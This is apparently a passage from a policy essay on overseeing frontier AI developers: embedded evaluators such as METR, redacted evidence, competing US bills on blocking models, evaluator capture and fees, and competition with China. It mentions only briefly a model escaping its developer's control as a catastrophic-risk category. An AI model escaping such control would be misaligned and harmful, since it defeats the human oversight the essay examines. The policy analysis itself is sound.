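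Its agreement partly makes up for this. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive the complete, unredacted findings even if the public doesn't, and Transluce can take a dispute over access directly to the committee. Pension trustees similarly read confidential reports on behalf of members who never see them. The arrangement depends on the committee being willing to act against a company whose success enriches the foundation.

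On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent the evaluators from reaching a definite finding. Apollo could say this because its agreement lets it explain the limits on its work in public. This right places little burden on OpenAI and helps readers a great deal, since they might otherwise assume that no problems existed because the evaluators found none.

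### What METR could and could not publish

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of what an embedded evaluator can achieve. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

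METR estimated something that outsiders could not have worked out from public information, and published the estimate with a range. It thought the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had probably doubled, but would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. An overseer could act on such an estimate, for instance by requiring a developer to slow down if the central figure passed a stated level.

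Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (see the section on computing power). METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

This is harder for readers to accept because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to weigh it. Another expert might reach a different figure from the same data, but no other expert outside the company can see it. In the Unilever case, Mercury's records came out in court, where the other side's witnesses could dispute what they meant.

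Under an earlier arrangement, Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The company made no redactions, and the evaluators didn't change their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's own report, so there was less to redact. Evaluators with better access learn more confidential information, so the public may see a smaller share of what they know even as their conclusions improve.

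A government could receive the full evidence in confidence, as bank supervisors do. ARI's plan would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, and to report any material change within four business days. Under such a rule, officials would have known about the 1.97 in August without relying on Anthropic's public wording.

### What a government could block

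Two texts have dominated the US debate over federal AI legislation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft among lawmakers when Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could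 suspend a model.

The word "imminent" would make this power almost useless for enforcing a loss limit. If an assessor estimated that a developer had a 3 percent monthly chance of causing a catastrophe, three times the AI Futures Project's illustrative cap, a judge could still reasonably decide that the catastrophe wasn't imminent. The Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have qualified either, since it injured nobody and no report put the damage anywhere near $1 billion.

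The court procedure would add further obstacles. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft never tells the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

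| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft | ARI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators | Federal standards and licensing | Evaluators certify themselves | Government examines first, and may accredit private firms later |
| Stopping a model | Doesn't bar states and their courts from suspending one | Only a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Senior officials can order an immediate halt, which lapses after 72 hours unless they go to court |
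| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides them | Overrides them, and bars states from suspending a model | States can demand more than the federal minimum |

Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its security requirements and in how it deals with escaped models and automated AI research. Evaluators who discovered an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. But the department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any stricter rule would need another act of Congress.

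Under ARI's plan, by contrast, officials could stop the model before they argued about it. A court would still need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to extend the stop order, so officials could not use this power to enforce a monthly probability cap either. The plan would deal with less urgent breaches through the developer's own framework, which would have to state the conditions for stopping. If a developer and its examiners disagreed over whether a safeguard was good enough, the developer would have to halt until they settled it.

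A waiting period is easier to enforce than any power to block dangerous models. Under Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, a regulator would only have to show that a company used a significantly more capable model in capabilities research before the wait ended, not that the model was dangerous. Similarly, when a manager breaks a limit on single holdings, trustees can object without proving that the shares will fall. Amodei would also let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially.

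None of this has much legal force yet. Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further than the leaked text, since he wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases. The essay is an early outline rather than a bill, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted is a voluntary experiment. The FRONTIER Act was still before Congress in October. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

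### Captured evaluators and paid ones

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

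When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it publicly concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's claim of very low risk from automated research (METR, 2026). It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that emerged later. A captured evaluator would probably not have published the criticism, but it might well have endorsed the company's conclusion, so the episode is only moderately reassuring about METR's independence.

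An evaluator that works at a company's invitation is under pressure to soften its report, because the company could refuse to invite it back. A law requiring developers to admit evaluators would remove much of that pressure, and Amodei, Lifland and ARI all support one. ARI would go further and use government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve staff who permanently supervise the largest banks. Such examiners can also fail, as when JPMorgan's main regulator knew about the bank's breaches in January 2012 and did not follow them up.

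Evaluators may also go easy on developers who pay them. METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment but got free use of the company's models, and Transluce is working for OpenAI on similar terms. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

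A fee that doesn't depend on the result can still influence it if the developer chooses the evaluator. Suppose each of five firms has an independent 20 percent chance of approving a developer that deserves to fail. If the government assigns one of them at random, the developer has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the developer can consult all five and hire the most agreeable, the chance that at least one would approve is

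1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

ARI proposes that, once enough accredited firms exist, the developer pick one examiner for each kind of risk and the government assign another. The government would keep doing some examinations itself so it could tell when the private firms were too lenient. Someone has to fund the work, even if having examiners refuse payment altogether seems cleaner. METR needed two and a half people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company, and a regulator would have many questions about several companies.

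### Political misuse, antitrust and China

A government that can stop a dangerous model can also stop one for political reasons. ARI reports that the Trump administration already regularly blocks the release of frontier models, based on criteria it hasn't specified. Developers therefore can't show that they have stayed within the limit. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself from a capricious executive branch that had already targeted it.

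Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. ARI would let only named senior officials issue emergency orders, under criteria written into law and with quick court review.

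A published number would also restrain the overseer. If an official accused a developer of recklessness, the developer could point to an audited 14 percent under a 15 percent cap, just as a fund manager can point to a tracking error within the mandate. An estimated probability of catastrophe would protect the developer much less, because a hostile official could choose assessors who were likely to report a high one.

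Antitrust law creates a different obstacle, because it generally forbids competing companies from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to slow down would do that. In September Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between competitors or to grant a narrow waiver for them. According to Constantin, more than a thousand people at AI companies had already asked in July for a mechanism to pace development. The antitrust obstacle is an argument for a limit set by law, because companies that obey the same rule don't have to make an agreement with one another. A company that delays its own model without consulting its rivals, as Anthropic did, doesn't need a waiver either.

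Competition with China limits how strict any American rule could be. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project expects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, that delay would use up about 30 to 80 percent of a 6 to 12 month lead. The loss could be smaller, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would also have to wait for them.

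Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that the United States therefore can't do it alone. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. So far the two governments have got as far as a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
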